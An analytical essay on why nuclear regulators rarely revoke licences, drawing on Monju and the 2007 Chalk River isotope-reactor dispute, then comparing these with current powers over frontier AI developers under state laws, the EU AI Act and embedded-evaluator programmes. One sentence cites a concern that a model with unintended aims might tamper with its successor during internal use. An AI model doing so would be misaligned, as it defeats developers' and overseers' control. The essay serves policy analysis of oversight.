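Monju, a Japanese prototype reactor, had none of those advantages. It was a fast breeder, cooled by liquid sodium and designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it used. It started up in 1994, leaked about 700 kilograms of sodium the following year, and stayed shut until 2010, partly because its operator had tried to hide the extent of the damage. Three months after the restart, a fuel-handling machine fell into the reactor vessel, and Monju never ran again.

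In 2012 it emerged that Monju's operator, the state-owned Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), had missed inspections on almost 10,000 of the plant's 39,000 pieces of equipment. *Monju Fast-Breeder Reactor Set for Decommissioning* puts the number of missed checks at 9,679. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *FY 2015 Annual Report* describes what followed. The authority ordered corrections in May 2013. That autumn JAEA reported that it had finished, but the authority disagreed. JAEA submitted a completely revised report in December 2014, and inspectors then found more violations. In November 2015, many devices in the maintenance plan still lacked the right safety classification.

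The authority concluded that JAEA was not qualified to run the Monju reactor. On 13 November 2015 it recommended that the science minister, whose ministry oversaw JAEA, find an operator that could run the reactor safely or, if that proved too difficult, fundamentally reconsider the project. According to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, this was the first time the authority had used its power to make such a recommendation. The recommendation had no legal force, but the minister had to reply and was given about six months to do so.

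On 27 May 2016 a committee appointed by the ministry set out what Monju's new operator would need, according to World Nuclear News' *New operator sought for Japan's Monju reactor*: a safety plan suited to an experimental reactor, maintenance as good as at any other nuclear plant, the ability to continue developing the technology, and strong governance. The committee had interviewed people from the electricity industry's federation, JAIF reported, but it did not name a successor. Japan's utilities ran water-cooled reactors and had little reason to take on an idle sodium-cooled one. Most people who knew how to run Monju already worked for JAEA. The government had also reorganised and renamed the plant's operator twice since the sodium leak, in 1998 and 2005, and doing so again with much the same staff would have convinced few people.

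In December 2016 the government decided to scrap the Monju reactor. Its reasons included poor maintenance and staffing, unclear responsibilities, and the more than $4.6 billion it would cost to meet new safety standards, according to NucNet's *Japan confirms Monju decommissioning at cost of $3.2 billion*. The recommendation had at least forced a decision on a plant that had barely run in 20 years. That decision was easier because closing the plant did not reduce the electricity supply.

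World Nuclear News' *Japanese government says Monju will be scrapped* reports that the governor of Fukui, the prefecture where Monju stands, said JAEA could not safely dismantle the reactor alone. The government promised to oversee the work, which it expected to take 30 years, and appointed a coordinating team. According to World Nuclear News' *Regulator approves Monju decommissioning plan*, the team included JAEA. JAEA (2016) announced on the day of the decision to close Monju that it would carry out the decommissioning. JAEA therefore kept the reactor, its fuel and its sodium, although the regulator had judged it unfit to run Monju. It finished moving the fuel out of the reactor in 2022.

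## Whether a licence becomes too consequential to withdraw

Nobody revoked Monju's licence, although the Japanese regulator had publicly judged its operator unfit and the reactor had barely run in 20 years. Monju therefore doesn't fit the most obvious explanation for why revocation is rare, that society cannot do without the plant. There are at least four other explanations, and each predicts different behaviour by regulators and owners.

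| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| A shutdown already removes the danger of running the reactor, so revocation adds little safety | Regulators stop bad plants but leave their licences in force, even at plants nobody needs |
| Revocation would weaken control of a site that still needs a responsible holder | Regulators revoke licences where somebody can take the hazard away, and rarely where it has to stay |
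| Society depends on the output | Regulators hesitate to stop plants as well as to revoke licences, most of all when nothing can replace the output |
| Regulators are too trusting, too close to the industry or wary of litigation | They are slow at every step, including fines and orders |
| The threat works because regulators seldom carry it out | Owners give way when a regulator threatens them |

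Whether a licence is too consequential to revoke is a separate question from whether a plant is too consequential to stop. A regulator may find it easy to keep a reactor shut for years and still have good reasons not to revoke its licence. The reverse is also possible, at least on paper, because American law lets the government keep a needed plant running after revoking its licence.

### The enforcement pyramid

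The best-known argument that a threat can work without being carried out is in Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A later article, *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, calls their work arguably the most influential recent model of how regulators enforce rules.

The model is based on the mixed motives of the people regulators deal with. In studies of nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies, Braithwaite found that some managers obeyed the law only when it was profitable, some obeyed because it was the law, and many did both at different times. Managers who care about money will exploit a regulator that relies only on persuasion, but a regulator that starts with punishment insults people who would have complied anyway, and its inspectors spend their time in court.

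Ayres and Braithwaite recommend tit for tat. The regulator cooperates until a company cheats, then punishes it, and forgives it once it complies. They cite Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls in the Second World War. He estimated that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule and 5 per cent would try to evade it. The remaining 75 per cent would probably obey, but only if the threat to punish the evaders was credible.

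Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid arranges a regulator's responses by severity. Persuasion is at the base, followed by a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, and a plant shutdown or temporary suspension of the licence. Permanent revocation is at the top. Wider layers represent responses the regulator uses more often, and most cases end in persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that regulators with more severe sanctions available can resolve more cases through persuasion, because a company that knows about those sanctions will settle early.

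Ayres and Braithwaite's evidence for this is suggestive at best. A study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies found a group that had enormous powers, such as closing a broadcaster or stopping production on an oil rig, but almost never used them. They call such agencies "benign big guns". They admit that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than others, so a regulator may have left its powers unused because companies feared them or because it did not dare to use them.

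The book also gives the main objection to relying on revocation. Some regulators have no effective power except to withdraw a licence, which is too drastic for nearly every offence. Companies know this, so the threat has little credibility, and even a very severe law can go largely unenforced. Ayres and Braithwaite compare such a regulator to a country that has nuclear weapons but no conventional forces. They also warn that an agency that rarely uses its greatest power may face "political capitulation" the first time it tries.

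They propose more steps in between, so the regulator can answer each offence in proportion. Revocation then has the narrower purpose of removing owners who respond to neither persuasion nor money. Regulators told Braithwaite's team about nursing home owners who had let the government close them down rather than follow its instructions.

The NRC's pyramid has most of these steps, but there is a wide gap between a fine and a long shutdown. The book cites research by Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin showing that a company can gain by holding out while a regulator negotiates, unless the delay brings heavier penalties. The owners of Salem and Millstone gained years this way by offering one improvement plan after another.

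The threat of a shutdown order still had some force after long disuse. By November 2001 the NRC had not ordered a running reactor to stop for 14 years, but FirstEnergy made its first concession over Davis-Besse on the day it learned that an order was before the commissioners. It gave up about half of the three months in dispute. There is no similar example of a reactor owner giving way because it feared losing its licence, so the most severe sanction that works in practice for nuclear regulators seems to be a long shutdown.

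### Chalk River, 2007

Canada's nuclear regulator obtained a shutdown of the National Research Universal (NRU) reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, but then lost control of the shutdown. The reactor started up in 1957 and belonged to Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. The reactor made about half of the world's medical isotopes, radioactive materials that doctors use to diagnose heart disease and cancer, among other things. Hospitals cannot stockpile the most important one, technetium-99m, because it loses half its radioactivity every six hours, and the material they extract it from lasts only days.

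In August 2006, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) renewed the NRU reactor's licence on the understanding that AECL had completed seven safety upgrades. One was an emergency power supply, built to survive an earthquake, for two of the main pumps that circulated heavy water to cool the reactor's fuel. AECL had not connected it to either pump.

The consultants Talisman later reviewed how this had happened. AECL wrote in December 2005 that all seven upgrades were "fully operational". It gave a similar assurance in May 2006, when the reactor's managers knew that the pumps were not connected. According to the copy of the review on the CNSC's website, the managers did not believe that the licence required the connections, and AECL's system for tracking its commitments did not include them.

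AECL's chief nuclear officer, Brian McGee, replied that the CNSC's staff had also known. He told Parliament that AECL's annual safety reports for 2005 and 2006 had listed the work as incomplete. The CNSC's president, Linda Keen, answered that its commissioners, not its staff, grant licences, and that the commissioners had relied on AECL's assurances. Both accounts could be true, and they suggest poor communication within both the CNSC and AECL.

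AECL shut the reactor for routine maintenance on 18 November 2007 and planned to restart it four days later. CNSC staff doubted AECL's argument that the reactor was fit to run. According to the CNSC's copy of the review, they warned AECL that they were preparing a strong letter recommending against a restart. AECL then agreed in writing to keep the reactor shut. Keen later said that the CNSC would otherwise have ordered it to stay shut. Negotiated shutdowns of this kind are common in the United States.

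The Federal Court's *Reasons for Judgment and Judgment* (2009) sets out what followed:

- **27 November.** AECL proposed restarting with only one pump connected. The CNSC replied that this would need a change to the licence, a hearing and an adequate safety case.
- **2 December.** AECL dropped the proposal and said it would connect both pumps first.
- **7 December.** AECL returned to the idea of one pump.
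- **8 December.** Gary Lunn, the natural resources minister, asked Keen for an immediate hearing. Keen said she was still waiting for AECL's application.
- **9 December.** AECL promised the missing information by 13 December.
- **11 December.** The CNSC received a cabinet directive to take account of patients who depend on isotopes. The government introduced an emergency bill that afternoon.
- **12 December.** The bill became law.

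The House of Commons' *Bill C-38* (2007) let AECL run the reactor for 120 days despite the licence conditions on the pumps, if AECL itself was satisfied that this was safe. The bill's preamble gives the isotope shortage as a reason for the law. According to evidence on openparliament.ca, AECL connected one pump on 14 December, restarted the reactor on 16 December and resumed isotope deliveries on 18 December.

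### The two accounts of the risk

The House of Commons questioned both sides on the evening of 11 December. *House of Commons Hansard #35 of the 39th Parliament, 2nd session* (2007), on openparliament.ca, records McGee's estimates and, in another part, those of Barclay Howden, a senior CNSC official.

| Pumps connected to the new supply | AECL's estimate of how often such an accident would happen | CNSC's estimate of the improvement |
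|---|---|---|
| Neither | Once in 1,000 years | None |
| One | Once in 50,000 years | About 100 times less likely |
| Both | Once in 500,000 years | About 1,000 times less likely |

AECL's figures imply that the reactor would become 50 times safer with one pump connected and 500 times safer with both. The CNSC's factors were twice as large, a small difference for such estimates, so the two sides largely agreed about how much the pumps mattered.

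They disagreed about what to compare the reactor with. AECL compared it with the same reactor in earlier years. The pumps already had two power supplies, one backed up by batteries and a diesel generator, and the new supply would be a third. McGee said that if an earthquake cut off both existing supplies, operators would have about half an hour to act, and the fuel would begin to fail after about an hour. Even then, he said, workers and the public would receive radiation doses within the guidelines for power reactors.

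The CNSC judged the reactor against its licence. Howden called the reactor's condition before November "not an acceptable situation", according to openparliament.ca. A fire, flood or tornado could also cut the power, and damaged fuel could release radioactive material into the air. Fifty years without such an accident did not show that the reactor would survive one. Howden agreed that one pump would make the reactor safer than before, but wanted to check AECL's case first. Keen said that any Canadian research reactor would have to meet the two-pump standard, and that the chairman of the American NRC had told her he agreed with it.

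The shutdown was already harming patients. The health minister, Tony Clement, described delayed diagnoses, cancelled treatments and hospital layoffs, though some provinces had suffered much more than others. He said that two or three days of lost production meant about 210,000 fewer procedures worldwide. Lunn later gave a figure of 25,000 procedures a day, which would be 50,000 to 75,000 over the same period.

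Even with Lunn's figure, the argument for running the reactor on one pump was strong. If AECL's accident rate was right, the chance of a serious accident during the 120 days was about 1 in 150,000. Two outside experts also advised the government that the reactor would be safer with one pump than it had ever been. But the CNSC had good reason to check AECL's figures, because the company had twice told it that unfinished work was complete.

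The argument for an emergency law was weaker. Keen told MPs that the CNSC could decide about a week after it received a complete case. AECL had promised its information by 13 December, so a decision could have come around 20 December, four days after the actual restart, though McGee did not expect one that month. The law therefore gained between a few days and several weeks of production. It might have gained more if AECL had again sent an incomplete case.

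Keen feared that AECL would be regulating its own reactor and that the CNSC might have no control over it at all. The exemption was narrower, covering only the conditions on the pumps, but it still let AECL decide whether its own unfinished safety work mattered. The CNSC resumed full oversight on 11 April 2008 (Dalton, 2008, *Canadian Regulators Resume Full Oversight of Research Reactor*).

### The dismissal of the regulator's president

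On 27 December Lunn wrote to Keen that the affair cast doubt on whether she had the "fundamental good judgement" her post required. Keen replied on 8 January that his letter contained no allegation of personal misconduct. She accused Lunn of improper interference with an independent body, as an MP's summary on openparliament.ca shows, and asked for an independent review. The cabinet removed her as president on 15 January, the night before she was due to appear before a parliamentary committee. It let her stay as an ordinary commissioner, but she resigned in September.

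Lunn defended the decision to the House of Commons committee the next morning. He said that Keen, as the CNSC's chief executive, need not have waited for AECL's paperwork and could have used the CNSC's powers to call an urgent hearing. In his view, the CNSC's legal mandate was broad enough to take account of patients who depend on isotopes. An opposition MP asked which part of the law made a nuclear safety regulator responsible for supplying isotopes. The directive about patients had reached Keen only hours before the government introduced its bill, leaving her almost no time to act on it.

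During the December debate, a government MP had also questioned Keen's politics, asking whether an opposition politician she had once worked for as a civil servant had recommended her appointment (openparliament.ca). Keen said that she did not know and had never belonged to a political party. Sheila Fraser, Canada's auditor general, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Natural Resources that the affair raised questions about the independence of regulators, but she declined to judge the events themselves (*Evidence*, 2008).

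In April 2009 the Federal Court ruled that the government had lawfully removed Keen as president. She had a secure term as a commissioner but served as president "at pleasure", so the government did not have to prove misconduct (Chase, 2009, *Ottawa's ouster of nuclear watchdog lawful, court rules*). The ruling concerned the terms of her appointment and did not settle who had been right about the reactor.

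The affair closely resembles the political defeat that Ayres and Braithwaite warned about, even though the CNSC used only pressure and a negotiated shutdown. Parliament overruled the CNSC within four weeks, and its president lost her post. Future presidents have reason to be cautious as a result, although it is hard to tell whether the CNSC has become more so.

### Why idle plants keep their licences

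Nobody in the NRU dispute proposed revoking AECL's licence. The law left the licence in force and set aside some of its conditions. The case therefore shows that a reactor can be hard to shut down because of what it produces, but it doesn't show that this output protects the licence.

Plants that have already stopped are a better test of whether regulators leave licences alone mainly because customers depend on the output. Once a reactor has been shut for two years, its customers have found other supplies, so revocation should be easiest then if that were the main reason. Regulators still avoided it at Peach Bottom, Millstone and Davis-Besse, which people may have wanted back eventually. They also avoided it at Monju, though few people expected much electricity from that plant.

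The other explanations are better, though none is complete. Halting a dangerous activity does not always make revocation pointless. The NRC suspended the licence of KTL Roudebush, the Kansas City radiography firm, and revoked it ten months later. Japan revoked JCO's permission when the company's plant was already idle. Both governments evidently saw some value in revocation, perhaps as punishment or as a guarantee that the same managers would not return.

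These cases fit the explanation about site control more closely. The radiographers could hand their sources to another company, and JCO stayed on its site with a parent that could pay. A power reactor's fuel cannot be removed quickly, and few organisations could take over its care. But radiography firms are also small, easy to replace and unlikely to win a long court case, so their treatment also fits the explanations about output and timid regulators. Monju counts against those two explanations, because its regulator was outspoken and the country did not need the plant. However, it is only one case, and its operator belonged to the state.

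Japan may provide a better test in future. Its law now keeps most safety duties on a company that has lost its licence, which removes much of the practical objection to revocation. If site control were the main obstacle, Japan should become more willing than Britain or the United States to revoke a reactor licence for cause. That does not appear to have happened yet.

There is plenty of evidence that regulators are too trusting. GAO's *Major Management Challenges and Program Risks* (1999) found that NRC staff had repeatedly given the owners of three poorly performing plants more time. Some of the problems behind Cooper's 1994 shutdown dated from 1974, when the plant opened. The NRC first fined one owner well after its plants had begun to decline. In 1998 the NRC rejected proposals to assess managers' competence directly, although its officials and the industry agreed that competence was perhaps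 the most important factor in safety.

The same report mentions six reviews between 1979 and 1994, whose combined criticism was that the NRC was too punitive and too concerned with paperwork. These criticisms are compatible because a regulator can be strict about documents, which are easy to check, and patient with bad managers, who are hard to judge and may go to court.

The NRC's excessive trust in owners explains well why many shutdowns came late. It explains less well why the NRC then left the licences in place, because the NRC became very demanding once a plant was shut. At Millstone it imposed an outside design check, so friendship with the owner was probably not why it left the licence alone. Fear of litigation is harder to rule out, since an owner would have much more reason to fight a revocation than a restart condition.

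The evidence is not enough to distinguish between all five explanations. Two of them are that revocation would add no safety and that it would weaken control of the site. At nearly every power reactor, either one would lead to the same result, a stopped plant with its licence in place. A regulator could have both reasons, and regulators rarely explain in their published decisions which mattered more.

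The rarity of revocation also cannot show whether the threat works. A regulator would revoke no licences if owners feared revocation and complied in time, or if they thought it impossible and ignored the threat. Distinguishing the two would require knowing what owners said privately when a regulator mentioned their licence. Such evidence exists for a shutdown order, in what FirstEnergy's president told investigators about Davis-Besse.

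### Spare capacity

Long shutdowns are strong evidence against the claim that a power reactor is too consequential to stop. Lochbaum counted 51 outages of a year or more at American reactors. In 1997 GAO listed Connecticut among six states that relied on nuclear power for more than half of their electricity. All three Millstone reactors were shut at the time, and the state's only other reactor had closed permanently. The regional grid was strained, but other power stations made up the difference.

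Japan and France have both managed without most or all of their reactors. Japan got more than a quarter of its electricity from reactors before the Fukushima accident but ran none from September 2013 to August 2015, and it paid heavily for imported fuel. In the late summer of 2022, more than half of France's 56 reactors were out of service, some because of cracks in their pipes. France became a net importer of electricity that year for the first time in decades.

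Davis-Besse and the NRU reactor at Chalk River are the main cases suggesting that a licence can become too consequential to withdraw, but they support different claims. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had delayed the Davis-Besse shutdown largely to spare the owner, FirstEnergy, the expense. The plant shut for two years soon afterwards, so the region's need for its electricity was not great enough to prevent a shutdown. Davis-Besse therefore suggests that a shutdown can be too expensive for an owner, and that a regulator may give that expense too much weight. The public's need for the output overrode the regulator only at Chalk River.

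There was almost no spare capacity to replace Chalk River's isotope production. AECL had planned two replacement reactors, called MAPLE, due to make isotopes by the end of 2000. Technical faults still kept them out of use seven years later, and AECL abandoned them in May 2008. Only a few other reactors in the world made the same isotopes in quantity. According to openparliament.ca, Clement told MPs that hospitals everywhere turned to those reactors when NRU stopped, and that the South African one was shut for maintenance.

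The same reactor shut down for much longer in May 2009, when it began leaking heavy water. Electricity Forum's *NRU reactor not likely to go online before 2010* reported AECL's early attempts to assess the damage. The reactor did not restart until August 2010, 15 months after the leak. Doctors rationed isotopes and used other kinds of scan. Patients suffered delays, but the health system got through the shutdown.

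Losing the reactor had physical consequences at least as serious in 2009 as in 2007, but in 2009 the government had no choice because the reactor could not run with a leaking vessel. In 2007 the government could choose between certain harm to patients and the risk of a very unlikely accident. A plant that is "too consequential to stop" is therefore usually one that officials might stop for an obvious danger but not for an improbable one, and most of the dangers a safety regulator deals with are improbable.

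Spare capacity matters most when the evidence against a plant is uncertain. If other plants can replace its output, a regulator can shut it on reasonable suspicion, even at the risk of being wrong. Otherwise the regulator needs much stronger evidence, and the owner knows this. Faults shared by many reactors are especially difficult because they can force several to close at once. In 1979, the NRC ordered five reactors shut at the same time because of one computer error.

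Current pressure to keep old reactors running will further test whether a licence can become too consequential to withdraw. California planned to close its last nuclear plant, Diablo Canyon, by 2025. In 2022, its legislature was worried about electricity shortages and voted to keep the two reactors open until as late as 2030. It also offered the owner a loan of up to $1.4 billion. The NRC then allowed the reactors to run past their licences' original expiry dates while it considered the owner's application for renewal. In Britain, EDF extended Hartlepool's life while the station was at ONR's highest level of attention.

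Hartlepool also shows that a country can manage for weeks without a plant it wants to keep for years, since both reactors were out of service for part of last winter. Its extension makes an early permanent closure less likely but does not prevent a safety shutdown. Such a shutdown could become harder if Britain's other old reactors close before new ones open, because each remaining station would then supply more of the electricity on cold, still evenings, when it is hard to replace.

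## What authorities can already stop at a frontier AI developer

No government appears to license frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic need no permit to build a model, so no regulator can stop them by revoking a permit. Three American states have passed laws aimed at these companies, but those laws only allow authorities to demand information and seek fines. The European Commission can go further and take a model off the market.

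An authority could step in at three stages: during training, when large data centres run for weeks or months to produce the model; during internal use, when the developer's staff work with it, for example to write code for the next model; and after release, when customers can use it too. A power that applies only after release may come too late. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, writes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use. For instance, a model with aims its developer did not intend might tamper with its successor.

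### Information and fines in three states

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and report serious safety incidents to the state.

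| Law | What the authority can demand | Maximum fine | What it can halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation | Nothing |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours, a statement of who owns the company | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Nothing |
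| Illinois, SB 315 | Safety framework, incident reports and, from 2028, a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Nothing |
| European Union, AI Act | Documents, and access to the model for testing | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Release, but generally not training or purely internal use |

The California penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*, applies when a company fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation equals about 18 hours of its revenue, and much less time for the leading developers. Nuclear fines are also small compared with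 the cost of an outage, but the NRC can keep a reactor shut as well.

Authorities come closest to being able to stop a company through its duty to follow its own framework. If the company commits in its framework to pause training when a model reaches some dangerous ability, the attorney general can fine it for continuing. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

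California's Office of Emergency Services also receives summaries of what developers conclude about the risks of using their models internally. According to the digest of SB 53 on CalMatters, these summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. The office can therefore learn that a company considers an unreleased model dangerous, but SB 53 gives it no power to do anything about the model.

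Lawmakers in California and New York first passed stronger bills. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose work led to SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). New York's original bill prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

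Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amended act follows California's much more closely. Both the New York State Senate's text of the act and the copy of California's in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) contain the statement that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

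New York kept one requirement that is slightly like licensing. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* says the statement must include the company's identity, its contact details and, if it is privately held, its ownership. Developers also pay a share of the department's costs. This is registration, because the company does not have to show that its model is safe. A new office in the department can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office would probably need new legislation before it could refuse a company permission to train.

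Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026, and the audits start in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and explain each deviation. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed, says the copy sent to the authorities is redacted too. The attorney general could presumably demand the redacted text in an investigation, but would first have to suspect that something was missing.

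After a bad audit, the auditor cannot order repairs, and the state cannot suspend the model until the developer makes them. The state can fine a developer for skipping the audit or for breaking the developer's own framework. Federal law might also displace some of these duties. SB 315 already lets developers comply with equivalent federal rules instead of the state's, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and the White House has ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

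### The European power to withdraw a model

The EU AI Act puts the European Commission in sole charge of the rules for general-purpose models. Articles 91 and 92 let it demand documents and test a model, including through access to the source code. Article 93 lets it ask the developer to comply with the act, to reduce a serious risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall applies to copies that customers already have.

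The act uses the word "request", but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its yearly worldwide turnover, which is about 11 days' revenue. The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The NRC's confirmatory orders work in much the same way, and the Commission will probably find negotiated commitments attractive for the same reasons the NRC does.

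These enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Developers have until August 2027 to make models already on the market in August 2025 comply. The Commission does not appear to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model in the four months it has had these powers, but that is too short a time to conclude that it won't.

The Commission's power under Article 93 has two large gaps. The act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its preamble generally treats a model used purely for internal processes as not on the market either. The Commission therefore cannot use Article 93 to halt a training run in California or stop a company from using an unreleased model in its own research. The second gap is that recall depends on how the developer released the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers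 can switch off access within minutes, but once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can keep a copy.

Authorities have already stopped AI products under older laws unrelated to catastrophic risk. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, changed its privacy notices and age checks, and then restored the service. The order worked much like a shutdown order with conditions for restart, but it came four months after ChatGPT's launch, when far fewer people and businesses relied on it than now. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, agree to delete facial recognition models it had built from customers' pictures.

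### What a licence would add

At present a developer may train and release a model unless an authority can show that it has broken a rule. If it needed a licence, the developer would first have to show that it met a standard. This difference matters most when the evidence is uncertain. NRC staff wanted proof of a fault before closing Davis-Besse, even though the NRC had licensing power. An authority without that power would have to supply even more of the proof itself.

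The authority could also take back all or part of the permission, or attach new conditions to it. Some of these powers don't require a licence, since the Commission can withdraw a model without having approved it. But a licence could apply to training and internal use, which the European power does not cover.

China comes closest to requiring advance permission. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), companies whose public services could influence opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. In practice they wait for official approval before launch, and that approval covers the product rather than the company that trains the model. The authorities can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. The rules mainly control what services tell the public,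 and they exempt research and internal use that do not reach the public.

### Proposals to license developers or models

Proposals for a fuller licence date mainly from 2023, after ChatGPT brought AI to legislators' attention. Most explain what would need permission in more detail than how a regulator would withdraw it.

| Proposal | What would need permission | Suspension or revocation |
|---|---|---|
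| Sam Altman's testimony to the US Senate, May 2023 | Any project above a set level of capability | An agency could take the licence away |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Wide release of a frontier model, and possibly its development | No worked-out procedure |
| Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, September 2023 | Development of advanced general-purpose models | Silent, though the licence would depend on keeping up safety programmes |
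| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | No licence, but release would require taking part in federal testing | Nothing to revoke; fines of at least $1 million a day |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | No licence for the systems it bans | Nothing to revoke |

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was the most direct, telling senators he would create an agency that "can take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards". He did not explain what would happen to a company's existing models, or to customers relying on them, after it lost its licence.

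In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made the fullest early argument for regulating frontier AI. They wanted governments to develop safety standards, make developers register and report, and enforce the standards. Their options for enforcement included voluntary compliance, a supervisor that could punish violations afterwards, and licensing. They compared licensing with the permits that governments require in aviation, power generation and drug manufacturing, and thought it justified only for the highest-risk activities.

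Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body in their 2023 framework. Their 2025 bill, which Congress has not passed, relies on testing by the Department of Energy instead, but would tell the department to plan a permanent system of oversight. A developer that released a model without taking part in the testing would face a daily fine that would soon far exceed the state laws' penalties. The bill would still let the developer train the model first.

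The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further, but it has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Where the ban applied, officials would have to judge which systems had the forbidden traits rather than which developers to trust, and that could be just as hard.

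### Objections to licensing

Critics argue that licensing protects large companies from competition. A rich developer can afford lawyers and safety staff, while a new one may run out of money waiting for approval. Altman's support for licensing in 2023 increased this suspicion. Supporters reply that a licence can apply only to the few companies that already spend huge sums on training, and the three state laws show that legislators can draw such a line. This answers the worry about small start-ups fairly well, but it is less reassuring for a medium-sized company about to cross the threshold.

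A licensing system that reduced competition too much could also make its own licences harder to withdraw. If it left two or three developers serving most customers, each could become as hard to replace, and so to stop, as Canada's isotope reactor was in 2007.

Governments may also lack the skill to judge a model. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has pointed out that inconsistent testing methods make results hard to compare. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also reports her warning that the software around a model can change its capabilities, so testing the model alone may miss a danger. Supporters of licensing reply that a regulator can charge fees, hire experts and use outside evaluators. New York already plans to charge developers for its disclosure work.

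Money would help, but the science is immature. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. A regulator would face the same uncertainty, which weakens the case for a detailed technical standard but does not justify leaving the decision to the developer, whose own researchers are also unsure.

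Development might also move abroad. A company can't move a reactor, but it can train a model in another country and then copy it anywhere. A country could respond by licensing access to its market, so that foreign developers must meet the same standard as domestic ones. The EU already applies its rules to any company that offers a model there. This protects against some harmful releases, but not against a company that trains a dangerous model abroad and keeps it for its own use. Relocation is a less serious objection to licensing if other countries with large data centres adopt similar rules. It is a stronger objection to a state licence than to a national one, because moving from California to Texas is much easier than leaving the United States.

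### Embedded evaluators and resident inspectors

While legislators have concentrated on disclosure, some developers have let outsiders work inside their offices. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that this had begun with a team from METR. Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic has compared them with the resident examiners regulators place in banks.

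The NRC's resident inspectors get similar access, but by law. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.70, requires a plant's owner to give them office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The NRC chooses and pays its inspectors, and an owner cannot remove them because it dislikes their findings.

OpenAI's programme is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. Altman had promised access at "employee level", but NPR found the pilot much more restrictive in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff, whom OpenAI had to approve, get six weeks, starting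 in early December. They can ask for more access during that time, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

| | NRC resident inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Federal rule | Agreement with the company | Agreement with the company |
| Who publishes the findings | The NRC | METR | Transluce |
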